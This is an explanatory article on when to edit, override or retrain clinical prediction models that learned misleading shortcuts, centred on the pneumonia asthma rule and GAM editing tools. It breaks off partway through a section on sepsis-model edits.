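# Editing a trained model's decision rule or retraining it: when each is a legitimate way to correct a learned shortcut

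## Learned shortcuts and the ways to correct them

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases to predict new ones. During fitting, the computer finds regular links between the facts of a case and its outcome, which become the model's decision rules. A learned shortcut is a decision rule that predicts well on the past cases but misleads in the job the owners want the model to do. The owners can change the rule by hand, block its effect on the output, or retrain the model on different terms. The choice matters most where predictions decide how people are treated, and the standard example comes from a hospital project of the 1990s.

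### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to lower the cost of treating pneumonia. About one in nine of the hospital patients in their records died, but many of the others could have recovered at home for a small fraction of the cost. The group wanted a model to estimate each patient's risk on arrival, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home with antibiotics. They tried many kinds of model on the same records.

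One was a rule learner, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). It searched the records for rules of the form "if these findings hold, predict this outcome" and produced a list that a doctor could read in full. For example, one rule classed a patient younger than 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 as low risk, and another classed a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk. Where rules conflicted, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger sum.

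The program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student training neural networks on the same data, describes what happened in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). The group showed the rule to doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger for anyone with pneumonia but, after some thought, said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and come in early, and hospital staff treat them as high-risk patients from the start, often sending them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics had almost half the chance of dying that other patients had, Caruana said in a Microsoft Research podcast (2018).

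*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the best-known account of the project, states the intensive-care explanation as fact. When Caruana later retold it, he used "probably" in nearly every sentence, which suggests that the explanation began as the doctors' interpretation of the pattern. But the danger doesn't depend on the details. If a model scored asthmatics as low risk and doctors sent them home because of that score, the patients would lose the care that had made the score low.

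### What the models learned from

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the larger of the project's two datasets, the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. Each patient is a row in a table. Forty-six of the columns hold features, the facts a model may use, such as age, heart rate, blood tests and whether the patient has asthma. Another column holds the label, the outcome the model has to predict, which here was whether the patient died in hospital.

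Training adjusts the formula's free numbers, called parameters, to fit these rows. The project's neural network for this dataset passed each patient's features through a layer of eight intermediate units to a single output between 0 (survival) and 1 (death). The training program compared the output with the label and adjusted each of roughly 600 parameters slightly to narrow the gap, going through the records 20,000 times. Nobody programmed in anything about asthma. Logistic regression, the standard method in medical statistics, is much simpler. In its basic form, it gives each feature one parameter, called a weight, adds up the weights for a patient's findings and converts the sum into a probability.

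The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of the patients and held out the other 4,352 to test the finished models. Testing on held-out patients catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but not one that has learned a shortcut. The held-out asthmatics had gone through the same hospitals and received the same fast, aggressive treatment, so the asthma rule predicted their survival too.

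The problem came from the label, which recorded who died after hospital treatment, while the doctors wanted to know who could safely go without it. The team knew about this gap. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that a model built only from inpatients had learned the risk of dying as an inpatient. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption the whole plan depended on, that a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. That may well hold for most patients, but the doctors had good reason to think it fails for asthmatics, even though the rule about them describes the records correctly (whether this failure makes the rule false is a separate question).

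Shortcuts also turn up in models that work on images. Illinois Public Media, in *How Can Doctors Be Sure A Self-Taught Computer Is Making The Right Diagnosis?*, reported how a researcher named Zech examined a Stanford algorithm for reading X-rays. The software highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced its result, and Zech noticed that it was using the edges of the image instead of the lung. In a 2024 interview with the *North Carolina Medical Journal*, Caruana said that every model ever trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are statistically true but wrong for the intended use. This is a practitioner's estimate, though he has spent about thirty years looking for such problems.

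### Why the team gave up its most accurate model

Caruana and colleagues report that on one of the two datasets the neural networks reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that, between a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome and one who did not, the model gave the higher risk to the one who had it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

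The two figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), who tested eleven models on 686 held-out patients from the smaller dataset. Their outcome included severe complications and emergency admission to intensive care as well as death, and 79 of the 686 patients had it. The size of the gap is somewhat suspect, because logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but only 0.774 when trained on all 1,601, a drop the team suspects came from its method of choosing variables. The rule learner, whose rules anyone could read, scored 0.851, close to the best network's 0.863. On the larger dataset, the networks led logistic regression by only about 0.02. The famous comparison therefore overstates how much predictive performance the team had to give up for a readable model.

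The project gave up the neural networks anyway. Caruana assumed that his network had learned the asthma rule, since it had learned from the same data, but he told the project that this did not worry him much because he could probably find a way to remove it. He was more afraid of similar rules that the rule learner had happened not to print out, since the project would have no warning of them. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical case. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk, and doctors following it would send pregnant women home. Nobody could find such a rule by looking at the network. Cooper and colleagues had already written in 1997 that a trained network is hard to inspect and hard to modify with medical knowledge that the training data lack. The project went ahead with logistic regression,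 which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but represented the rule as a single visible coefficient.

Two decades later, the worry gained some support. Caruana and colleagues trained a generalized additive model (GAM), whose prediction is a sum of separate readable curves, on the larger of the old datasets. The model learned the asthma rule again, along with rules that lower the predicted risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana also lists heart disease. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Caruana believes the 1990s network had learned these rules too, which is a reasonable inference from the shared data but not a finding from inspecting the network.

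### Three kinds of correction

A *post-hoc edit* directly changes a trained model's parameters or internal parts without retraining it. In logistic regression, the asthma rule is a single negative weight, and the edit replaces that number. Suppose a patient's other findings put the predicted risk of death at 11 per cent. Logistic regression adds on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where 11 per cent is about −2.1. An asthma weight of −0.7 lowers the sum to −2.8 and the predicted risk to just under 6 per cent. This weight is invented for the example, but it halves the odds, which is close to the effect Caruana described. Changing the weight to zero gives the asthmatic patient a predicted risk of 11 per cent, the same as anyone else with those findings, and changing it to +0.7 gives 20 per cent. Caruana and colleagues mention both setting the weight to zero and making it positive.

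An *output override* is a rule that changes or blocks a model's output without changing the model. A hospital could keep the faulty equation and add a rule to admit every pneumonia patient with asthma, whatever the predicted risk. The equation would still yield 6 per cent, but that figure would no longer affect whether these patients are admitted. An override needs only the patient's record and the model's output, so it works just as well on a network whose internal workings nobody understands. However, it covers only the shortcuts that somebody has already noticed.

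*Retraining* means running the learning procedure again, in whole or in part, with changed data, labels, variables or constraints. Retraining a regression equation is usually called a refit, and it estimates all the coefficients again. The owners change the inputs to the procedure and accept the parameters it produces. Caruana and colleagues list three ways to retrain the neural networks, and each has a drawback.

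The team could leave the asthmatics out of the training data, but the new network would then have no evidence about asthma. Ordinary training never adjusts the weights on an input that is zero for every patient, so those weights would keep their random initial values. The network's output for an asthmatic patient would then be partly arbitrary, unless the team also removed the asthma input.

The team could instead keep the patients and drop the asthma variable. The network would no longer receive the diagnosis, but its inputs would still include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which may carry part of the same information.

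The last option is to relabel every asthmatic as a death, to reflect the intensive care they received. This would get asthmatics admitted but, as the paper acknowledges, it also confounds care with death. The output for an asthmatic would no longer estimate anyone's chance of dying.

Researchers cannot obtain data that could show the true risk of sending asthmatics home. Cooper and colleagues considered the ideal study, a trial that randomly assigns pneumonia patients to home or hospital, and called it unethical because it would send some severely ill patients home.

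These corrections differ in how many predictions they affect. Changing the asthma weight in a logistic regression changes predictions only for patients with asthma. Retraining can change every parameter, and therefore the scores of patients without asthma too. All of these corrections require a human decision. Someone editing the weight has to choose +0.7 over +0.3, and someone retraining the model has to decide which patients to drop or whose labels to rewrite. The decision is easier to overlook in retraining because it affects the final numbers less directly.

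### Changing a rule and overruling a case

All of these corrections apply to everyone with the feature, including future patients. A doctor who reads "low risk" on one asthmatic's chart and admits her anyway corrects only that decision. The model's rule stays the same, so the next asthmatic gets the same low score and depends on the next doctor to notice the error.

The pneumonia score that doctors came to use shows the difference between an output override and case-by-case judgment. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) sorted patients into five risk classes. In one cohort, only seven of the 1,575 patients in the three lowest classes died. In the version that appears in the MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)*, low blood oxygen adds 10 points, and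 a total of up to 90 points leads to a recommendation of treatment at home, so a patient with low oxygen can still be classed as an outpatient. According to the manual, many clinicians consider low oxygen an absolute reason to admit. A hospital that made this its policy would have an output override that applied to every patient with low oxygen. The manual also advises doctors to consider admission, or home nursing visits, for patients who are frail, isolated or living in unstable conditions, which requires someone to judge each case individually.

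Doctors routinely overrule a score in this second way. Most major guidelines tell them to combine a severity score with clinical judgement, according to the review *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support Software*. The expert review *Ten Issues for Updating in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2023) estimates that up to one third of hospitalised patients with a low-risk score may have some reason not to be treated at home. A doctor who departs from the score in a single case is therefore using it as intended. The facts of that case are enough to justify the departure, but changing the rule requires evidence about the whole class of patients it covers.

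The distinction between doctors overruling a model and an output override is not always clear. If every doctor on a ward overrules the model for every asthmatic, the ward effectively has an output override, but one with no author, date or written record.

Whether a correction is legitimate depends on who changes what, on what evidence, and who can check it. Editing the asthma weight meets these criteria fairly well. Doctors who treat pneumonia said that asthma is dangerous and gave a believable explanation of how the opposite pattern got into the records. The edit changes one number, and a colleague can read the equation before and after. But neither the doctors' claims nor the held-out data determine how large the new weight should be. Asthmatics in those records did survive more often, so an equation with a positive asthma weight would probably predict their deaths less accurately than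 the original, and a team that judged corrections by test score alone would restore the shortcut.

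## When a learned rule counts as an error

The asthma rule correctly predicted survival in patients outside the training data, so calling it an error requires a standard other than accuracy. People object to learned rules on four grounds. A rule may be noise, a pattern that appeared by chance in one set of records. It may describe the training records correctly but fail where the owners use the model. It may hold in both places but predict something other than what the decision depends on. Or it may be true and relevant, but the owners have no right to use it. More records of the same kind can expose noise, but they don't help with the other three faults.

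### Noise

In the GAM that Caruana and colleagues trained on the old pneumonia records, a curve shows how age affects the predicted risk. It is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from about 66 to 90, levels off, and then drops above 100. The team suspects that the drop isn't real, because very few of the patients were over 95. They had fitted the model 100 times on random resamples of the records, and above age 90 the fits varied so much that a flat line would be equally consistent with them.

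Most doctors would probably flatten the curve's drop at age 100. But a footnote in the paper suggests that people who reach 100 may belong to a rare group with genes that help them survive, in which case the drop is real. The curve also jumps at 67 and 86. The team suggests that the jump at 67 may reflect retirement, which changes people's activity and health insurance. The jump at 86 may be chance, or doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. If they do, the jump is a real pattern produced by treatment, like the asthma rule, and smoothing it away as noise would hide that difference in care.

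A fresh sample would test whether the drop is noise, since a chance pattern is unlikely to recur at the same age. A chance dip among a handful of centenarians would also mislead every user, insurers as much as doctors, which isn't true of the asthma rule. In a later talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana removes the drop by forcing the curve never to fall with age, then calls the original model correct for actuarial use, meaning for insurers. If he includes the drop in that, he must think it is real.

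### Rules that fail in use

Some patterns appear consistently in the training records only because of how somebody compiled them. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, found two such patterns in a widely used database of intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. They trained a model made up of 126 rules, each of which picks out a group of patients by a few measurements. Fifteen clinicians then rated how the risk of death in each group compared with the average, without seeing how many patients had died. The team ranked the rules by these ratings and again by actual deaths, then investigated the rules whose two rankings differed most.

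One gap came from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. The lowest score normally means deep unconsciousness, but the database also recorded it for intubated patients, because a breathing tube prevents staff from assessing their responses. Of the 6,493 intubated patients, 19 per cent died, compared with 28 per cent of the 1,236 patients who scored below 8 without a tube. A model trained on this mixture underestimates the danger of a low score. It would predict too few deaths among low-scoring patients in a hospital that leaves the score blank for intubated patients, because the low scores there come only from patients who really are unresponsive.

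The model learned a stranger rule from the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled air. It treated values slightly above the average of 332.6 as a sign of danger, although they look healthy. More than half the patients had no measurement, and the team had filled those gaps with the average. Nearly all of these patients were breathing without a tube. A value slightly above the average therefore meant that somebody had measured the ratio, and patients with a measurement more often than not had a tube.

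The pneumonia records contain a similar problem. Whoever prepared them apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0, so 91 per cent of the patients have a rate of 0 and none has a rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered an actual heart rate of 80, the GAM would estimate the risk from a part of its curve where the records contain no patients.

Records from the place where the model will be used can reveal such faults, but held-out records from the same database can't, because the same people coded them in the same way as the training data. Retraining on corrected records is a sound remedy, and probably a better one than adjusting the affected rules one at a time.

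### The asthma rule and the question it answers

The pneumonia records measure a different risk from the one a doctor needs when deciding on admission, so cleaner records would not have corrected what the model learned about asthma. The labels let a model estimate P(death | x), the share of patients with chart facts x who die under the care that hospitals usually give them. The doctor needs P(death if not admitted | x), the share who would die if the hospital sent all such patients home. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) calls the first the risk "under current care" and the second a "potential risk", meaning the risk under a stated choice of treatment. The potential risk is the target quantity, the number the model ought to estimate for this decision.

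An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose 11 per cent of patients without asthma die, whether at home or in hospital. Among asthmatics, 5 per cent die with the fast treatment they now receive, and 25 per cent would die without admission. On the log-odds scale, 11 per cent is −2.09 and 5 per cent is −2.94, so the regression learns an asthma weight of −0.85. The doctor's 25 per cent is −1.10 in log-odds, which would require a weight of +0.99.

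| Asthma weight | Log-odds for an asthmatic | Predicted risk of death | Whose risk this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.85 (learned) | −2.94 | 5% | Asthmatics who get the usual fast treatment |
| 0 (deleted) | −2.09 | 11% | Patients without asthma |
| +0.99 (needed) | −1.10 | 25% | Asthmatics whom the hospital sends home |

Deleting the rule therefore corrects only part of the error. It raises the predicted risk from 5 to 11 per cent, short of the 25 per cent the doctor needs. If the hospital admitted only patients with a predicted risk above 15 per cent, it would send asthmatics home both before and after the deletion. Setting the weight to zero implies that asthma makes no difference, which no doctor on the project believed, so it is not a neutral choice.

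### Why retraining on the same records cannot help

If hospitals admit every asthmatic with pneumonia and 5 per cent of them die, the records don't show how many would have died at home. The figure could be 25 per cent, or only 3 per cent if home care works well, and the records could be identical in every row. A learning procedure produces the same model from identical records, so it can't be right about home care in both cases. A larger network doesn't change this, and more patients from the same hospitals only make the estimate of 5 per cent more precise.

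Retraining with a constraint doesn't help much. The team could require the asthma weight to be zero or higher, but because the data pull the weight down, it would end up at zero and the prediction would be about 11 per cent again. To reach 25 per cent, someone has to supply the missing information by rewriting labels, adding data from elsewhere or fixing the weight at +0.99. Editing the weight by hand also requires someone to supply that information.

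Records of asthmatics who stayed at home would help somewhat, but doctors would mostly have kept only the mildest cases out of hospital, so their death rate would understate the danger to the rest. A randomised trial would be unethical, which leaves records from before a treatment existed, studies of other populations, or doctors' estimates.

### An insurer, and rules that nobody may use

Caruana has argued that the asthma rule is neither right nor wrong in itself. To set prices and reserves, an insurer needs to know how many of its customers will die under the care they will actually get. For that purpose, 5 per cent is the correct figure and the unedited model is the better one. An insurer using the hospital's repaired model would overestimate deaths among asthmatics fivefold. The rule becomes an error only when somebody uses it to decide who gets the treatment that made it true. The insurer's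 figure also depends on that treatment continuing, and would become wrong if hospitals began sending asthmatics home.

The same case shows that a rule can be accurate and relevant but still unusable. If a law forbade insurers to set prices by medical history, the asthma rule would predict exactly what the insurer wanted to know, but the insurer could not use it. Race and sex are more familiar examples. For these, as for asthma, Caruana proposes keeping the variable during training and then editing out its effect, although other variables that carry the same information make this harder. No dataset can settle whether a model's owner may use such a rule, and the model will usually score better on held-out cases if the rule is kept.

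Some rules are open to both objections. Suppose doctors have long given one group of patients worse care. An accurate model will predict worse outcomes for that group, and a hospital that reserves a scarce treatment for patients with good prospects will then deny them the treatment. The prediction is unsuited to this decision because it describes outcomes under poor care. Many people would also say that the hospital has no right to use it, even if no one disputed the figures.

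### Chest pain and chronic lung disease

Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive treatment explains the GAM's rules about chronic lung disease and chest pain, as it does the asthma rule. They write that they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation supported this. In his later talk, Caruana adds an obstructed airway to these conditions.

The suspicion is reasonable for chest pain, though it has less support than the asthma explanation, which came from doctors who had thought about how they treated such patients. Chronic lung disease is harder to judge. Each term in a GAM shows what a variable adds after the model has accounted for all the others, and this model also had terms for blood oxygen, carbon dioxide, breathing rate and the number of diseases. If chronic lung disease kills mainly by lowering blood oxygen, the oxygen term already includes that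 risk. The weight on the diagnosis could then be negative even though the patient's total predicted risk was high and correct. A doctor who made that weight positive would count the same risk twice.

Van Geloven and colleagues describe a British model of death from COVID-19, fitted to the records of more than 17 million adults, in which smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so those terms probably accounted for much of smoking's harm. The model's developers had warned against interpreting the smoking term as a causal effect, but policymakers at first took it as evidence that smoking protects people, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield people at high risk.

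Before editing the lung-disease term, a team should check the unadjusted death rate of patients with the disease. If they died more often than other patients, the negative term probably offsets risk already counted in the model's other terms. If they died less often, early and aggressive treatment becomes a much better explanation.

### Predicting what a treatment would change

Statisticians call an estimate of the target quantity a prediction under intervention. The asthma case is one of many where an ordinary model gives something else. A New Zealand model of heart disease and stroke, fitted to more than 400,000 people, includes whether a person takes blood-pressure drugs. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the drugs, it predicts a five-year risk of 15 per cent, which falls to 11 per cent if the entry is changed to "no drugs". Van Geloven and colleagues, who worked through this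 example, attribute the difference to health problems that led doctors to prescribe the drugs and that the model doesn't record. Fitting the model only to people who weren't taking the drugs would still have put her risk at around 11 per cent, because those people were healthier to begin with.

Developers commonly get closer to the right number by combining an edit with retraining. They fix the weight on the treatment at an outside value, such as a pooled result from randomised trials, and let the learning procedure estimate the remaining weights. According to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the outside estimate has to apply to the population in question, be free of bias from unmeasured differences between treated and untreated people, and come from an analysis that adjusted for the same variables as the model. The last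 condition is needed because an odds ratio changes with the variables adjusted for, even when nothing is biased. A hospital therefore couldn't simply copy an asthma figure from another study.

Fixing a weight also makes the model somewhat less accurate, because it no longer fits the records as closely as it could. Sperrin and colleagues note that the learned weight for blood-pressure drugs commonly has the opposite sign to their true effect, so the fixed value conflicts with the data. The model can also count the drugs' benefit twice when doctors use it on the same patient more than once. If a patient starts the drugs and her blood pressure drops from 140 to 130, at the next visit the model lowers her predicted risk once for taking the drugs and again for the lower reading they caused.

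Their solution uses separate sets of weights for the two jobs. One part of the model predicts risk under current care in the ordinary way, and the other adds the effect of changing the treatment. They tried several designs on the records of 4 million British patients. A single model that could handle many treatments had an average gap between predicted and observed risk of about 0.005, and the two-part version reduced this to about 0.001.

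With the invented asthma numbers, the two-part design would keep the learned −0.85, which correctly describes usual care, and add about +1.85 whenever a doctor asks what would happen to an asthmatic without admission. The answer is again 25 per cent. An insurer could use the same model with the second part switched off. The 1.85 still has to come from outside the records.

### Accurate models that harm patients

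*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking a model's accuracy after deployment can fail to reveal a harmful rule. The check does work in the asthma example. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, a model predicts risk only from whether a patient has it, and the hospital, which used to admit everyone, now sends the asthmatics home. With the same invented death rates as before, the AUC falls from about 0.53 to 0.44, worse than guessing, because the patients rated low-risk now die more often than the others. But the drop appears only after sending the asthmatics home has caused the deaths of a fifth of them.

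In other situations, the AUC rises as patients are harmed. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, so it reserves the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have short predicted survival, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients it helped. They now die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC rises.

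The team also proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either the patients' treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on them. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that, for example, 5 per cent of the patients given a 5 per cent risk have the outcome. A model that was calibrated before deployment and then improves care must therefore lose some of its calibration. A hospital that responds by retraining or withdrawing the model may be undoing that improvement.

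The theorems about harm and the AUC assume a single yes-or-no feature, a past policy of treating everyone or no one, and treatment decisions that always follow the model's threshold, which is rarely how hospitals work. A later paper, *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026), distinguishes the model's recommendation, the treatment the clinician intends, and the treatment the patient receives. It also doesn't assume that the predicted probability equals the risk under any particular way of using the model. If doctors ignored the model's low scores for asthmatics, as many surely would, the harm would be smaller than in the example above.

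Strict thresholds can also do damage slowly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies a form of artificial lung support to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. If stem-cell transplant patients fall below that threshold, they stop receiving the support, and their survival may get worse. The technology might later improve enough to save them, but nobody would find out because none of them would be receiving it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard the best safeguard as a trial in which researchers randomly assign caregivers to have access to the model or not, then compare how each group's patients fare.

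### Surprising rules that are true

If accuracy can't show that a rule is safe, experts have to judge it, and they are sometimes wrong about which surprising rules are mistaken. One of the earliest tests took place in Leeds around 1972. Tim de Dombal's team had built a program that calculated the probabilities of seven causes of acute abdominal pain from a patient's symptoms. Using figures from real patients' records, it did better than even the most senior clinicians. Some researchers thought that clinicians' estimates would work just as well and save the trouble of large surveys. Hasman recounts in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that when the team collected such estimates and ran the program on them, its performance fell significantly.

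Experts made the model worse at Leeds, but that result only partly applies to the asthma case. The clinicians replaced all of the program's probabilities at once, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with one suspicious rule. The Leeds labels, unlike those in the pneumonia records, also recorded what the doctors wanted to know. The program had to name the disease, and surgeons usually established the right answer when they operated, so expert knowledge wasn't needed to make up for something the labels missed.

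In the intensive-care study, Gennatas and colleagues tested clinicians' judgement one rule at a time. They found that clinicians underrated the danger of high blood urea and high bilirubin, both of which other research links to death, and appeared to overrate the danger of old age. In these records, patients of around 80 with reasonably good measurements otherwise died less often than the clinicians expected. A doctor who could edit the model might have raised the weight on age and made the model worse.

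Even here the clinicians may have been right to object. In both of the disputed rules about old age, the median oxygen ratio is 332.6, the value the team had filled in for patients without a measurement. This suggests that many patients in these groups had no measurement and were therefore breathing without a tube, which the clinicians couldn't have known from the rule they saw. Doctors may also admit only the sturdier 80-year-olds to intensive care. Either explanation would make the rule true of these records but a poor guide to old age in general.

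The team then tested whether removing the rules that clinicians disputed would improve accuracy. On held-out patients from the original database, removing them lowered accuracy. On a later version of the database with recoded measurements, and on new patients from the following four years, removing the most disputed rules raised it. Models built from the less disputed rules also reached their best performance with about 400 training patients instead of 800. But accuracy fell again when the team kept only the 53 rules on which clinicians and data agreed most closely, so some of the rules that clinicians had doubted were useful. The experiment supports the clinicians' judgement about which patterns would still hold after a change of coding or a few years. It doesn't show how well they can estimate the risk to patients who are never admitted to intensive care, because all of these patients were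 in intensive care when their outcomes were recorded.

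## Editing a model whose rules can be read

Gennatas and colleagues removed a disputed rule entirely. A doctor who objects to only part of a rule, such as the drop in predicted risk after age 100, needs a model that represents the effect of age in one place, where someone can edit it. A generalized additive model does this for every variable.

### How a GAM adds up risk

The formula is

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

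For a yes-or-no outcome y, the expected value E[y] is the probability of yes, and g converts that probability to log-odds. Every patient starts from the same score, the intercept b₀. Each fⱼ is the shape function of one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of scores for a pair of variables, such as age and cancer. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia GAM has 46 single terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pair terms.

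In models of this type, a shape function is a lookup table, and editing the model means changing a number in a table. The training program divides each variable into bins and gives each bin a score. It adjusts the scores in many small steps, one variable at a time, and then looks for pairs of variables that explain some of the remaining error. To make a prediction, the model adds the patient's scores to the intercept and converts the sum to a probability. In the pneumonia model, being under 50 contributes −0.27 and being 86 contributes +0.35. With an intercept of −2.2 (a risk of about 10 per cent) and all other scores at zero, the younger patient has a predicted risk of 7.8 per cent and the older one 13.6 per cent.

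### Why deleting a curve leaves the average alone

Different tables can give the same predictions. If somebody adds 1 to every age score and subtracts 1 from the intercept, no patient's risk changes, but deleting the age curve now has a different effect. Training programs avoid this ambiguity by centring the curves, which means subtracting each curve's average over the training patients and adding that amount to the intercept. Each curve then averages zero over those patients, so deleting it doesn't change their average score.

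In the earlier invented asthma example, one patient in ten has asthma, and the predicted risk is 5 per cent for asthmatics and 11 per cent for everyone else. Before centring, the asthma term is −0.85 for asthmatics and 0 for the rest, which averages −0.085. After centring, it is −0.765 for asthmatics and +0.085 for the rest, and the intercept is about −2.175. Deleting the term leaves only the intercept, so everyone's predicted risk becomes 10.2 per cent. This lowers the risk predicted for patients without asthma, which zeroing the weight in an ordinary logistic regression would not do. An editor could zero only the asthmatics' score and keep the others at 11 per cent, but asthmatics would still have a slightly lower predicted risk than everyone else.

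Caruana and colleagues write that removing a centred term introduces no bias into the predictions, which is exactly true only for predictions in log-odds. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) explain in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* that the intercept after centring is the model's average output in log-odds, and that converting this average to a probability does not give the average probability. In the asthma example, deleting the term lowers the average predicted risk from 10.4 to 10.2 per cent, and deleting a stronger term could change it more.

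### Pair terms and correlated variables

Deleting a variable's curve removes its whole effect only if the variable has no pair terms. One of the pneumonia model's pair terms covers age and cancer, and adds the most risk for the youngest cancer patients. If somebody deleted the cancer curve, this term would remain, and the model would still predict different risks for a 20-year-old with cancer and one without.

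Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, found such a leftover in a GAM that searches satellite images for overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that rise above a severe thunderstorm. They flattened a spike in the brightness curve that had given some dark pixels a high score, but a pair term for brightness and temperature still gave high scores to pixels that were both dark and cold. This helped in their case because it let the model find storm tops in shadow. In an admission model, a leftover pair term could preserve part of the shortcut.

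Correlated variables are harder to deal with because no single table shows the overlap. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a variable and retraining would change the curves of variables correlated with it. An editor can change the asthma term without touching any other table, but that term alone doesn't show how much of the asthma pattern the model has stored in other terms, such as wheezing.

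### The tools in GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for editing GAMs in a web browser without writing code. The user loads a trained model and a sample of patients, then selects part of a curve. The delete tool sets the selected scores to zero. The align tool sets them all to the score of the leftmost or rightmost bin, or to their average weighted by the number of patients. The interpolate tool draws a straight line between the two ends of the selection. The user can also drag scores up or down.

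Another tool forces the selected stretch to rise (or fall) throughout. It uses isotonic regression, which finds the scores that never decrease and stay as close as possible to the learned ones. More exactly, it minimises the sum of n × (new score − old score)² over the bins, where n is the number of patients in each bin. Here is an invented example with five bins:

| Bin | Patients | Learned score | After isotonic regression | After interpolation |
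|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Bin 3's score is lower than bin 2's, so the procedure merges them and gives both their weighted average, (40 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.9) / 50 = 1.14. This is still higher than bin 4's score, so the procedure adds bin 4 to the group and the average becomes 1.12. Bins 1 and 5 were already in order and keep their scores.

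Isotonic regression changes the curve less than interpolation does. It also preserves the average score, because each merged group keeps its own average. But it raises some scores and lowers others, including those of the 40 patients in bin 2, which drop from 1.20 to 1.12. An editor who cared only about missed cases could instead give each bin the highest score among that bin and those before it. The scores would then be 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.4, and nobody's predicted risk would fall.

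### The pneumonia edits

Wang and colleagues used the tool on a GAM trained on the same 14,199 pneumonia patients. A machine-learning researcher made the edits during a video call with a physician and two other researchers. The tool showed the effects of the edits on 5,000 randomly chosen training patients.

The team first edited the model's treatment of age. Above 100, the predicted risk fell to about the level of patients 20 to 30 years younger, and the team raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. The physicians argued that, without robust evidence for the drop, a hospital relying on it could deny old people care they needed. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients, a disproportionate number of them women. Two survivors among the 28 changed from correct predictions to false positives, and overall accuracy fell by 0.0004.

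Before flattening a drop in a curve, a team could use the curve's uncertainty to judge whether the drop is noise. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, derive a way to calculate that uncertainty without retraining the model on many resamples. Their method replaces the running sum of small adjustments with a moving average.

The team also smoothed the jump in risk between ages 86 and 87, where the predicted chance of death rose by 4.89 per cent, by drawing a straight line from 81 to 87. This raised the predicted risk for patients just below the jump. But such jumps can be informative. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* uses GAMs built from decision trees because they can detect sudden changes in risk that smoother models miss. A hospital that edits such a jump for admission decisions should keep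 the original curve to study its own care.

Finally, they set the asthma effect to zero, so that the model would assign asthmatics an average risk. Wang and colleagues call this conservative, concede that asthmatics may need a higher risk estimate than average, and leave the size of any further change to future experiments. With the invented figures used earlier, that further change would make up most of the correction.

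### The sepsis edits

Their other model used the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital to predict who should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label recorded whether a child had received the treatment, so the model was learning from doctors' decisions, including any delays or mistakes. Here the physician who had trained the model made the edits, after discussing them with the others.

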